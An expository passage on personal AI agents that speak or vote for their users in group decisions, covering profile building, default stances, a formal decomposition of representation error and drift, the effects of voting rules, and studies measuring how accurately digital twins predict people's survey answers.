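# Personal AI agents as representatives in group decisions: how well they express their users' views and how they drift from them

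## How a personal assistant comes to speak or vote for its user

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person. It reads that person's messages, keeps notes on their habits and wishes, and books, buys and writes on their behalf. Some agents now also state their users' opinions in groups, rank proposals and cast votes, often while the user is asleep or at work. An agent that does this is a *representative agent*, and the person it speaks or votes for is its *principal*. The word "principal" comes from research on people who act for others, such as brokers and elected officials. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) apply it to software in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, where the human remains the principal while the software exercises delegated authority. The term brings with it an old worry that someone who acts for another person on incomplete information may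 unintentionally go against that person's wishes.

People would let an assistant speak or vote for them mainly because they lack time. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a tenants' committee that decides on a rent increase while most tenants are away and learn of it only once it is final. Citizens' assemblies, where a sample of the public meets to discuss an issue, involve a few dozen people at once and take up several of their weekends. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) notes that parents care about their children's schooling, but most have no time to read the books the schools assign. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, give two other reasons. Some topics require training that most people will never get, and some decisions depend on private information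 that a company or government cannot readily share with the public.

### Models, agents and the products on sale

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the *prompt*, and computes a plausible continuation piece by piece. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. When it answers, the model can draw only on its training and the prompt, so yesterday's conversation has no effect on today's answer unless other software puts it into today's prompt.

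The model becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets its output trigger actions. The model produces a request, such as to look up Thursday in the calendar. The program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, until the task is finished. Either a typed message or a timer can start this loop. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps the user word a reply to a colleague, while an agent can in theory receive the colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. By working out what the user might want to say, the agent already represents the user in a small way.

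Such agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it keeps working after they close the app. By 21 October over 10 million people across the United States and Canada had set one up, and about a quarter of them were using it on a typical day, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, three weeks after Muse. Dots agents have their own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. At first individual subscribers needed a $100-a-month plan. By 2 December OpenAI had opened Dots to its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland,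 Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenClaw is an open-source alternative whose second major version changed its memory, automation and collaboration features, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

Hardly anyone buys a personal AI agent in order to vote. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and Meta's launch announcement mentions negotiating on a user's behalf but not voting. An agent that might one day speak for someone at a meeting is therefore likely to be the one that already does their shopping, with whatever notes it has gathered from that work.

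### The profile, and what fills its gaps

Those notes are the *profile*, the stored text or data about a principal from which the agent works out what to say. Product makers also call it memory. Much of it comes from ordinary use. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things Muse and Dots can reach. Meta (2026) advertises that Muse also acts on details a person mentioned only once, and users can tell it to forget particular things. One mention of a friend's nut allergy is enough for planning a dinner, but one complaint about taxes is weak evidence of how a person would want to vote on a budget.

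An agent can also build the profile by interviewing the user, and the questions it asks can influence the views the user expresses. Low and Duys give the example of a proposed ban on social media for people under 15. A parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also decides which answers to store in memory and how to interpret vague ones.

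OpenClaw keeps its profile of the user in plain files. OpenClaw's *USER template* starts almost blank, with lines for a name, pronouns and time zone, and a space for context with prompts such as "What do they care about?" and "What annoys them?". The agent fills it in over time. At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads this file and a longer file of general memories into the model's prompt. OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives a default limit of 20,000 characters per file, roughly 3,300 words, and 60,000 for all files together. The user file has a smaller limit of its own, and OpenClaw advises people to delete entries that newer ones have replaced. When a memory file exceeds its limit, the program usually gives the model a shortened copy, and the model finds the rest only if it searches the disk. Helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job receive neither the user file nor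 the memory file.

A *persona* is a description of a real or invented person, given to a model with the instruction to speak as that person. A shopping assistant uses its user's profile as background, but when an agent has to answer as its user would, the profile serves as a persona. Researchers often test agents on invented personas before they involve real people. Anthis and colleagues, for instance, have a model write a life story for each persona, because a bare list of traits such as age and occupation tends to produce biased and uniform answers.

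No profile covers everything, but a model still answers questions that the profile doesn't cover. If it is asked whether a building should replace its gas boiler and told nothing about who is asking, it will still give an answer, because it works by producing a likely continuation of the text it is given. That answer is its *default stance*, which reflects the text the model learned from and the later training its developer chose. On contested questions, the default stance may be a careful account of both sides, but a form with only two options doesn't allow that. Where a profile is thin, the model relies partly on guesses from what the profile does contain (such as guessing a nurse's opinion from her job and age) and partly on its default stance.

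In a group these gaps do not cancel out. Suppose that 120 flats vote on replacing the boiler through agents that all run on one model. Thirty profiles clearly favour replacement, forty clearly oppose it and fifty don't mention it. If the model's default stance favours replacement and nothing else influences those fifty votes, the motion passes by 80 to 40. If those fifty owners had not voted, it would have failed by 30 to 40. Using models from different companies would help only partly, since earlier research that Anthis and colleagues cite found that leading models reflect a relatively narrow set of human values.

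### From a ballot summary to a binding vote

Ruth, an invented user, illustrates how a personal assistant can become a representative. She is a nurse who works nights and owns a flat in that building of 120, where the owners decide jointly on repairs and charges. Her agent has handled her shopping and calendar for a year. Its profile of her includes her shifts, her savings for her daughter's tuition, and a remark that the neighbours' heat pump makes a racket.

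In October, Ruth's city sends out a ballot with fourteen measures and a ninety-page guide, and she asks her agent for a paragraph on each measure. She can check the paragraphs against the guide, and she decides every vote herself. Any influence the agent has comes from what it chooses to include and put first. For example, a paragraph about a bus lane gives a different impression if it begins with lost parking spaces than if it begins with shorter journeys.

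A week later, Ruth asks the agent how she should vote. It compares each measure with her profile and returns fourteen recommendations with reasons. According to AI Frontiers, websites already do a simpler version of this after asking a few questions. Ruth sees the advice but still fills in the ballot herself. If she stops reading the measures, every reason she sees will come from the agent.

Then the transport department invites comments on the bus lane, and the agent drafts two hundred words in the first person. Other people will read this as Ruth's opinion, though she didn't write it. She sees the whole text before it is sent and can rewrite or discard it. The commercial products also include a check at this point. Muse asks before it sends an email, and users can limit it to reading their mail, while Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Ruth approves the comment at six in the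 morning, at the end of a shift, and how much the check protects her depends on how carefully she reads the draft.

The owners' association meets on a Thursday evening, when Ruth is on the ward, so she sends the agent with a short brief: ask about the roof, and object to any rise in the monthly charge before spring. Someone unexpectedly proposes a heat pump for the building, and the chair asks each flat for a first reaction. Ruth cannot approve the agent's answer in advance, because the other owners will not wait for her to check her phone. The agent answers from her profile, and she reads its answer later in the minutes, after her neighbours have heard it.

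When the association moves its discussions to an online forum, Ruth tells the agent to check it every night and join any thread on which it knows enough about her views. Habermolt, a public platform that Low and Duys built, works in a similar way. The agent may ask Ruth about the particular question before it posts (a *topic interview*), or it may post from her profile without consulting her (*autonomous participation*). With autonomous participation, Ruth sets the schedule and the limits but doesn't decide on individual statements, and she may never learn that a question came up. She could check the agent's log (Muse, for example, shows its users a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do), but going through every thread would take up the time she wanted to save by delegating. A written rule such as "ask me before you discuss money" doesn't firmly bind the agent either if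 it exists only as a line in the prompt. OpenClaw's documentation describes the safety rules in its own prompt as advisory, and directs users who want hard limits to permissions on tools and channels.

In spring the association changes its rules so that an agent's ballot counts, and it holds a vote on the heat pump, which would cost $4,000 per flat. AI Frontiers describes a political proxy that might act without consulting its user when their voting history and past conversations clearly indicate a position, and ask when it can't determine the position with confidence. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) similarly would let each owner decide how much freedom the agent has and when to step in personally. The outcome then depends heavily on how well the agent judges its own certainty. Ruth's profile contains a complaint about noise and a note about tuition, which the agent could read together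 as a clear "no". If it does, it votes without asking her, and she sees the result the next morning. She can correct a forum post and tell the agent to ask more often in future, but she can't change the vote because the ballot has closed.

AI Frontiers proposes a partial remedy, in which the proxy guesses the user's answer to a new question, real or made up, and then checks the guess with them. The user learns how reliable the proxy is, the proxy learns how often it needs to ask, and each person can choose how often to be consulted based on their tolerance for mistakes. Low and Duys see the same technical problem of teaching an agent to tell whether it has a real basis for speaking or is guessing. The agent can also be set to a *delegate role*, in which it votes as Ruth would, or a *trustee role*, in which it votes for what it judges to be in her interest.

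For public elections, having the assistant cast the vote is still only an idea, and AI Frontiers itself calls it far more speculative than voting advice. Private bodies can move sooner, and people have already proposed AI proxies for shareholder votes. Komaitis and Chowdhury say any such body would need to be able to establish which agent is acting, for whom, what exactly that person authorised and for how long, and whether they can revoke it. Ruth's association probably has only a sign-up sheet, which wouldn't record most of this.

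### Proposals that came before the technology

The idea of a software proxy is about two decades old. Anthis and colleagues trace it through Cabri and colleagues' work on "e-democracy" in 2005 and Hilbert's "deliberationware" in 2007 to César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy", for which they cite a 2019 text. In augmented democracy, each citizen has a *digital twin*, a model that has data about that person, answers as they would, and takes part in politics on their behalf. Low and Duys, however, date augmented democracy to 2018 at the latest, and Lavi credits Gudiño with a very similar proposal that year.

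Augmented democracy gives every citizen a separate agent, or twin, under that citizen's own control. People easily confuse it with an AI politician, which would be one system that listens to everybody. In practice, researchers have been slower to give citizens control than to build the twins. In 2024, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues built twins from a short list of demographic traits and choices between pairs of policies, which Lavi sees as a shift from representing people to simulating them. Low and Duys criticize the whole line of work more sharply. They argue that whether a twin draws on personal data or on a single survey, the person gets no further say in how it represents them, and cannot correct it if it misread them at the start or if they later change their mind.

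In Lavi's 2025 proposal, an agent would represent each citizen by processing every piece of legislation and voting on it according to the citizen's preferences. This would make direct democracy workable in a large society. Lavi compares the agent to a hired lawyer, an expert who works for the client, rather than to a political copy of the citizen. Lavi also accepts that the proposal is "speculative", since the people who would have to set up the system would lose power by it.

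For most of this history nobody could run a serious test, because software could not hold a conversation well enough. Language models made such tests possible, and some of the early experiments took place at work rather than in politics. In 2024, Leong and colleagues tested agents that attend meetings for absent colleagues, and Hwang and colleagues worked on agents that speak in a user's voice. Zhu and colleagues followed in 2026 with agents that negotiate as delegates. An agent's mistakes are easier to correct in an office meeting, because the absent colleague usually knows the others in the room, hears within a day what the agent said, and can set the record straight in person.

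## What accurate representation and drift mean

Correcting an agent requires a standard for when it has gone wrong. The most direct standard is whether the position the agent expresses matches what its user thinks at that moment.

### The gap and its three parts

Suppose that views on the heat pump in Ruth's building run from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour). Write $a_t$ for the position her agent expresses at time $t$, and $p_t$ for her own view at that time. The gap between them is $a_t - p_t$. If time 0 is the day she sets the agent up, the gap splits into three parts:

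$$a_t - p_t = \underbrace{(a_0 - p_0)}_{\text{initial error}} + \underbrace{(a_t - a_0)}_{\text{movement of the agent}} - \underbrace{(p_t - p_0)}_{\text{movement of the person}}$$

*Drift* is the change in the gap since the start, so it consists of the two movements together.

In October Ruth is undecided, at 5. Her agent gives too much weight to her remark about the neighbours' noisy pump and puts her at 3, an initial error of −2. Over the winter it reads the owners' forum every night, and by March the posts in favour have moved its stated position up to 6. Ruth has meanwhile learned that the pump would be on the far side of the building from her bedroom, and she is now at 8. The gap is −2 again, but the gap alone doesn't show that both positions have changed or that the agent never learned where the pump would be. If the agent had stayed at 3 all winter, the gap would have grown to −5,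 so an agent can drift from its principal without changing its answer.

The parts should be considered separately because each needs a different fix. A better interview at the start would have caught the initial error but done nothing about the forum posts. An agent that held its position against the neighbours' arguments would still have missed Ruth's change of mind unless it asked her again.

A yes-or-no ballot hides much of this. In March, Ruth and her agent would both vote yes despite the gap. In October, a gap of the same size put the agent on the "no" side while Ruth was undecided.

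To use the definition, we also have to be able to find out $p_t$, but people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Researchers therefore sometimes report normalised accuracy, which is the agent's match rate divided by the person's own repeat rate. The definition also suits only an agent acting as a delegate. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that most research on AI representatives scores them against the preferences people express, which treats them all as delegates. If Ruth had set up her agent as a trustee, and it voted for the heat pump against her stated wish because the pump would lower her bills, it would show a large gap even though it did what she had set it up to do.

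An agent may also change its user's views. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants who helped shape their own agents endorsed the agents' views as their own, even where agent and participant had expressed things in clearly different ways. The agents may have better expressed what participants already thought, or participants may have shifted towards the agents' views. Asking people "does this represent you?" after showing them the agent's answer can't distinguish these explanations, so a careful test records their views before they see it. Outside a test, the difference may go unnoticed. Low and Duys warn that misrepresentation by agents could distort a group's decisions while giving the appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected may never notice.

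### One profile, several positions

An agent can also express different positions on the same day from the same profile. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists earlier findings that a model's measured political positions change with the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the order of the labels and the persona. It therefore tests a model on the same politician's post in seven ways. Five are direct questions, for example about agreement or support, and in the other two the model writes a reply or a comment.

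Tests with assigned personas suggest that questionnaires make an agent look more consistent than it is in conversation. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that models kept to their personas more consistently in structured tasks and longer responses. In chat, which is closer to ordinary use, models were not significantly more consistent on traits the persona specified than on traits it left open. They also kept to traits more consistently when those traits fitted a stereotype of the persona. An agent that reproduces Ruth's answers on a questionnaire could therefore still drift from her views in a meeting, particularly where she differs from the stereotype of a nurse.

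Some of this variation is legitimate. Ruth herself might stress cost to the other owners and noise to a friend, so her agent's statements should be compared with what she would say in the same setting. But a change in wording alone would not justify her supporting a heat pump when asked "should we install one?" and opposing it when asked "should we replace the gas boiler with one?"

Researchers can easily mistake an effect of context for drift over time. If they test an agent with a form in October and read its forum posts in March, the posts may differ from the form answers because the context changed or because the agent drifted. Giving the agent the same form again in March would distinguish these causes.

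### Copying a person or reaching the same decision

Knowing how far an agent's answers differ from its user's on every question would not settle whether the agent is good enough to represent them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider the obvious standard, a perfect copy that would be as likely as the person to say any given thing in every situation. They argue that this standard is both too strict and too weak.

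It is too strict because much of what people say makes no difference to the decision. One participant in their data wrote, with several apostrophes missing, that some sort of wealth tax should be mandatory but that a severe one would drive the wealthy and their money off "these islands". An agent can make the same point in tidy English without losing anything the group needs.

Scoring an agent one remark at a time is too weak a test because it leaves out what each remark leads to. In a live discussion, a slightly wrong objection changes the next draft, and everyone then responds to that draft. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of responding as its principal would in any one round, independently of the other rounds. Its chance of doing so in all of ten rounds is about 74%, and after the first departure the others are responding to something the principal would not have said.

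Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare outcomes. They call whatever turns people's contributions into a result the *decision mechanism*, which might be a vote or a mediator who drafts a joint statement. An agent represents a person well if, with the agent in that person's place, the mechanism produces results that are worth as much to the participants. They measure this as

$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*, \tilde{\pi}) = \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T},\; Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*, \tau)}\, Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi}, \tau)}\, Q(\omega)\Big)$$

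Here $\pi^*$ is the real participants' behaviour, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the behaviour of the same group with agents replacing some or all of them. The mechanism is $\tau$, and $f$ gives the distribution of outcomes $\omega$ that a group and a mechanism produce. $Q$ scores an outcome for each participant, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the possible outcomes, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. The measure is the largest difference that replacing participants with agents makes to the scores, across all the mechanisms and scorings under consideration. Despite its name, it is a discrepancy, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

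Jarrett and colleagues prove that a perfect copy of a person always passes this test. An agent also passes if it differs from the person only in features of speech that don't affect anyone's payoff.

The standard can also be lenient when a single vote doesn't affect the outcome. If 90 of the 120 owners oppose the heat pump, Ruth's agent could vote against her wishes and still score perfectly on that vote alone. Taking the worst case over many mechanisms helps, because the agent's vote could change the result under some of them, such as a rule requiring unanimity. But the formula scores only outcomes, so it doesn't count Ruth's wish for her neighbours to see her real opinion in the minutes.

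To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used data from an earlier study in which groups of three to five people in the UK looked for common ground on questions such as a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each participant wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data cover 1,662 of these episodes and 2,290 participants. The researchers took two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough guide to its size). They fine-tuned both models, training them further on examples, to write the critiques in people's place. They held back 330 episodes, with 462 participants and questions the models had never seen.

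The agents' prompt contained what the participant had just written about the question at hand, along with that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. The agents were therefore comparable to an agent that has just held a topic interview, and their results don't apply to autonomous participation. The past opinions and critiques helped much more than demographic details such as age, region and party.

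Jarrett and colleagues first replaced one participant's critique in each group and then everyone's. The revised statements scored clearly worse than the originals in both conditions when the models had no fine-tuning, but the same or only slightly worse when the models were fine-tuned.

A larger language model also compared the new statements with the originals. For the small model without fine-tuning, the score fell 13% short of the best attainable when one critique was replaced and 30% short when all were. The first shortfall was probably smaller because the mediator tended to disregard critiques that stood out. A single bad agent did little damage in that setting, but a real participant with an unusual objection might have had as little effect.

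No human participant rated the new statements. The scores came from a *payoff model*, a 1-billion-parameter language model that estimates how strongly each participant would agree with a statement. These scores can show that the substitution left the participants no worse off as far as the model can detect, but they can't prove that the participants would have agreed. If the model misses a distinction that matters to someone, it gives both statements the same score. The agents, the mediator and the payoff model were also all versions of one model, Chinchilla, and may well have missed the same distinctions. The experiment averaged over participants with a single mediator and a single payoff model, which is a much easier test than the worst case in the formula. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the most solid ground for any claim of this kind. They built the agents to simulate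 group decisions and did not recommend them as substitutes for people.

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and the team first presented the work at a workshop in 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents people use in late 2026. The definition is now the more useful part of the paper because it doesn't depend on any particular model.

### When errors lean the same way

Judging agents by outcomes changes which errors matter. Suppose 1,000 people vote through agents on a proposal that 550 favour and 450 oppose.

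| How the agents err | "Yes" votes for supporters | "Yes" votes for opponents | Total "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They make no errors | 550 | 0 | 550 | 100% |
| Every agent errs 20% of the time | 440 | 90 | 530 | 80% |
| Only supporters' agents err, 20% of the time | 440 | 0 | 440 | 89% |

When agents on both sides err, the proposal loses 110 of its supporters' votes and gains 90 from its opponents, so it still passes. When only the supporters' agents err, it fails 440 to 560, even though more of the votes are accurate overall. Whether errors favor one side can therefore matter more than how often they occur. With an error rate of $e$ on both sides, the majority's lead is multiplied on average by $1 - 2e$ (here it falls from 100 votes to 60), so the majority still wins on average if $e$ is below one half. If only the supporters' agents err, 51 wrong votes are enough to defeat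 the proposal, even though 94.9% of all votes are accurate.

Errors in both directions cancel reliably only in large groups whose agents err independently. Among 1,000 voters, random variation around the expected 530 votes in favour would defeat the proposal about 1% of the time. In Ruth's building, with the same proportions (66 owners in favour and 54 against), it would defeat the proposal about 25% of the time.

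When many agents fall back on the same model's default stance, their errors tend in the same direction. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports simulated elections in which some groups' vote shares were off by 10 percentage points or more, while individual accuracy stayed near 85%. Querying the models repeatedly didn't help because they repeated their mistakes.

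A lopsided error can also arise without any bias in the model. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a model of each person's preferences from past choices and then use those models to vote on new decisions. The team was building one for a charity that distributes donated food, and its models predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly. The paper's mathematical model treats a prediction as a random distortion of the person's true ranking, in which two options are more likely to swap places the closer they are in that ranking.

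Now suppose that the 550 supporters rank a heat pump just above a new boiler, while the 450 opponents rank the boiler first and the pump last of several options. Random errors will reverse many of the supporters' votes and hardly any of the opponents'. If a fifth of the supporters' votes flip, the count is close to the table's last row, and the supporters lose because their preference is milder, even though every agent is subject to the same kind of noise.

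Kahng and colleagues prove that voting rules that follow head-to-head majorities, including the widely used Schulze method, can fail in this way even when the true margins are large. The Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking, does better. If two options' true scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. This result covers random noise around each person's real view, but not a default stance that all the agents share.

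### How much users tell their agents

Agents also err because their users tell them too little, and users may have good reasons for that. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat disclosure as a strategic choice. In their model two people, Alice and Bob, must reach a joint decision. Each person's view is a single number, $\theta$. Each agent starts from the same prior assumption, $\mu$, which plays the part of a default stance. The user chooses how much to reveal, $\alpha$, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and the agent's expected position is then a weighted average:

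$$E[\theta'] = \lambda(\alpha)\,\theta + \big(1 - \lambda(\alpha)\big)\,\mu$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the user reveals more. The joint decision is the midpoint between the two agents' positions. Each user tries to minimize the squared distance between the decision and their own view, plus a loss from revealing information. This loss grows without limit as the user approaches full disclosure.

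If the default stance is 0 and Alice and Bob both want 3, each reveals two-thirds of the maximum under the simple weight and cost formulas in the paper's numerical examples. Both agents then argue for 2, which becomes the decision. Alice and Bob agree completely but get a result neither wants, because each saves effort, knowing that the other's agent will argue in the same direction.

If Bob wants −3 instead, each of them reveals eight-ninths, because whatever Alice holds back lets Bob's agent pull the decision further from her. The decision is 0, the midpoint they would have reached in person. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, people on opposite sides of the default stance reveal more than people equally far from it on the same side, who tend to rely on each other's disclosures.

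People close to the default stance do especially well. Suppose Alice wants 3 and Bob wants 0.5. In person, they would settle on 1.75. With agents, Bob reveals nothing, Alice's agent understates her view, and the decision is about 1.2, which is nearer to what Bob wants. Averaged over the group, decisions made through agents are never closer to people's wishes than decisions made in person, but agents can still be worth using when attending takes a lot of time.

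The model describes a plausible source of initial error, in which everyone who holds back information moves towards the same default. However, the model is purely theoretical, and some of its results follow directly from its assumptions. For example, nobody reveals everything because the model makes complete disclosure infinitely costly. It also assumes that users know each other's views and that they can withhold information from their agents but never mislead them, so it doesn't cover exaggerated instructions.

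Chen and colleagues also assume that Alice could describe her views exactly if she tried hard enough. An experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) casts doubt on that. Participants made 13 choices between lotteries and also wrote instructions for an agent to choose for them. Agents given people's past choices predicted them better than agents given their written instructions, though the difference almost disappeared for people whose instructions resembled AI-written ones. Many people evidently know what they want when they see the options but can't put it into a usable rule. Choices between lotteries are far simpler than opinions on a building's heating, so people would probably find it even harder to write instructions for the matters on which agents would represent them.

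### Majorities that win every vote

Even if every agent votes exactly as its principal would, some people may never get anything they vote for. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, note that if the most popular option always wins and the same 51% of voters agree in every round, that group makes 100% of the decisions. When an association votes twice a year, the losing side has plenty of time to change people's minds between votes, but agents would let it vote every night, leaving much less time for that.

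In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters argues that groups should use proportional rules when preference models vote on people's behalf, so that a minority with consistent views gets its way on a corresponding share of decisions. For example, suppose 60% of the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. A separate majority vote on each answer would rule out emojis every time, while a proportional rule would allow them in about 40% of answers.

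The Swedish mathematician Phragmén proposed one such rule for parliamentary elections in 1894. It tracks how often each voter has approved of past decisions and favours options popular with voters who have had little success so far. Suppose that 72 owners in Ruth's building always vote to save money and 48 always vote to invest. Over ten decisions, majority voting gives the savers all ten, while Phragmén's rule gives them six and the investors four. The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker than this example suggests. If a group of 40% can agree on an option in every round, at least 40% of the decisions must go to options that at least one of its members approves, but this need not be the same member each time.

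Chandak and colleagues tested several proportional rules on data from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Each person had answered only 13 questions, too few for an accurate personal model, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries and let the countries vote. They chose dilemmas on which the countries disagreed strongly. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than picking the most popular option each time.

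The researchers also trained a single model on pooled answers, with the same number from every country. It made the same choice as the most-popular-option rule in 84% of rounds. An organisation that trains one model on all its members' data is therefore still choosing a voting rule, and may have adopted something close to majority rule without noticing.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging separate personal models can have the same effect. It represents each person's priorities as an arrow whose direction determines how that person would rank any set of options. If 60% of people have an arrow pointing north and 40% have one pointing south, the ordinary average still points north, so the minority has no effect on the final ranking. Baharav and colleagues propose averaging the angles instead. The result lies 72 degrees from north and agrees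 with the majority on 60% of comparisons and with the minority on 40%. They prove that this method gives every group at least its proportional share over the long run if the options vary evenly in all directions.

This matters more when a group is divided. Baharav and colleagues compared five methods on three real datasets, about kidney allocation, food donations and the Moral Machine. People's priorities were so similar that all five methods performed almost identically. The methods differed once the researchers kept only the two features on which people disagreed most. In the kidney data, the worst-served person then got 0.3 times their proportional share under ordinary averaging, and 3.3 times that share when the researchers averaged the angles. Peters's case is therefore strong for groups with lasting factions, but makes little practical difference for groups that mostly agree.

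Proportional rules also have drawbacks. Decisions often depend on each other, and nobody is satisfied if a building's residents vote to buy a heat pump in one round and reject the wiring for it in the next. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule can be *strategyproof*, so voters can sometimes gain by misstating what they want, and an agent makes it easy to do this consistently. Proportionality is also in tension with the earlier result on noise, because the Borda count withstands random prediction errors well but Peters classifies it as majoritarian.

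A proportional rule will also treat agents that share an error as a faction. If the fifty agents that fell back on the default stance in the boiler vote did so in every vote, they would look like a united minority of 42%, and the rule would give 42% of the building's decisions to a view that none of their users had expressed.

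## Tests of how well agents predict a person's opinions

An agent that can infer a person's view on one question from their answers to others needs to rely less often on its model's default stance. Researchers test this ability by collecting many answers from a person, hiding some, and having a model predict the hidden ones from the rest. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the better studies ask the same people the same questions again a few weeks later. They can then compare how often the model matches a person's answers with that person's *test-retest* rate, which is how often their second set of answers agrees with the first.

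In 2024, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues built an early set of political twins to predict policy choices. Newer twins draw on hundreds of survey answers or a long interview, so the 2024 work is now mainly of historical interest.

### What the scores mean

Toubia and colleagues built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions, from which anyone can make digital twins. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, recount that the first twins made from it had an average accuracy of 72% on hidden answers and a normalised accuracy of 88%. Those two figures are enough to work out how consistent the people were:

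$$\text{repeat rate} = \frac{\text{match rate}}{\text{normalised accuracy}} = \frac{0.72}{0.88} \approx 0.82$$

People matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, and the twins fell about ten points short of that.

The 72% accuracy figure includes partial credit for close answers on numerical scales, so it isn't the percentage of answers that matched exactly. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83% on that question. In later studies with the same people, Peng and colleagues found that random answers scored 63% on this measure, so a score in the seventies can be only modestly better than guessing.

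A model can exceed the repeat rate, although researchers often treat it as a ceiling. Suppose Ruth leans towards the heat pump and would say yes four times out of five when asked. Two of her answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes would be right 80% of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 118% (80/68). So even a normalised accuracy of 100% would not prove that a model had captured everything stable in a person's views.

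The normalised score also depends on how long researchers wait before asking again. Few people change their minds within two weeks, but many do over several years. A longer wait therefore lowers the repeat rate, which raises a twin's score even if the twin is no more accurate.

### What an interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared several kinds of profile on the same people. The first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, ran its twins on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The current version runs them on Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and compares the two models.

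The team recruited 1,052 US adults in the summer of 2024. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, using a script written by other researchers. The script covers topics from the person's life story to their views on race, and the AI added about 80 follow-up questions of its own in a typical interview. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money, including the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

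The table shows how well Opus 5.5 predicted the participants' answers from each kind of profile. The survey column counts only exact matches on 150 questions. The normalised column divides each match rate by the participants' own match rate of 79.5%. The error in the games is on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Personality (correlation) | Games (average error) |
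|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same typical answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

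The first row uses no information about any individual, yet its normalised accuracy is 75%, so the fullest profile's 92% looks better than it is. The fullest profile closes about two-thirds of the gap between the first row and the person's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points), while demographic details close about a twentieth.

The short self-description did no better than demographics. Participants wrote a paragraph about their background and personality, which is roughly what a user would type into OpenClaw's blank profile. An interview helped much more. Removing a random 80% of each transcript preserved most of the benefit, lowering accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 2,400 words or so of questions and answers would fit within OpenClaw's default limit for one memory file, so space is probably a smaller obstacle for personal agents than getting the right material.

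An interview can also contain the answer to a test question. Peng and colleagues objected that nobody outside the team could tell how far the original interviews overlapped with the test questions. The current version of the paper compares every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and excludes 27 survey questions that were too similar. Even so, the interviews state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Finding relevant remarks in its notes is part of a representative agent's job, so this overlap is not a flaw when testing such an agent, but the results apply to agents whose notes contain such remarks.

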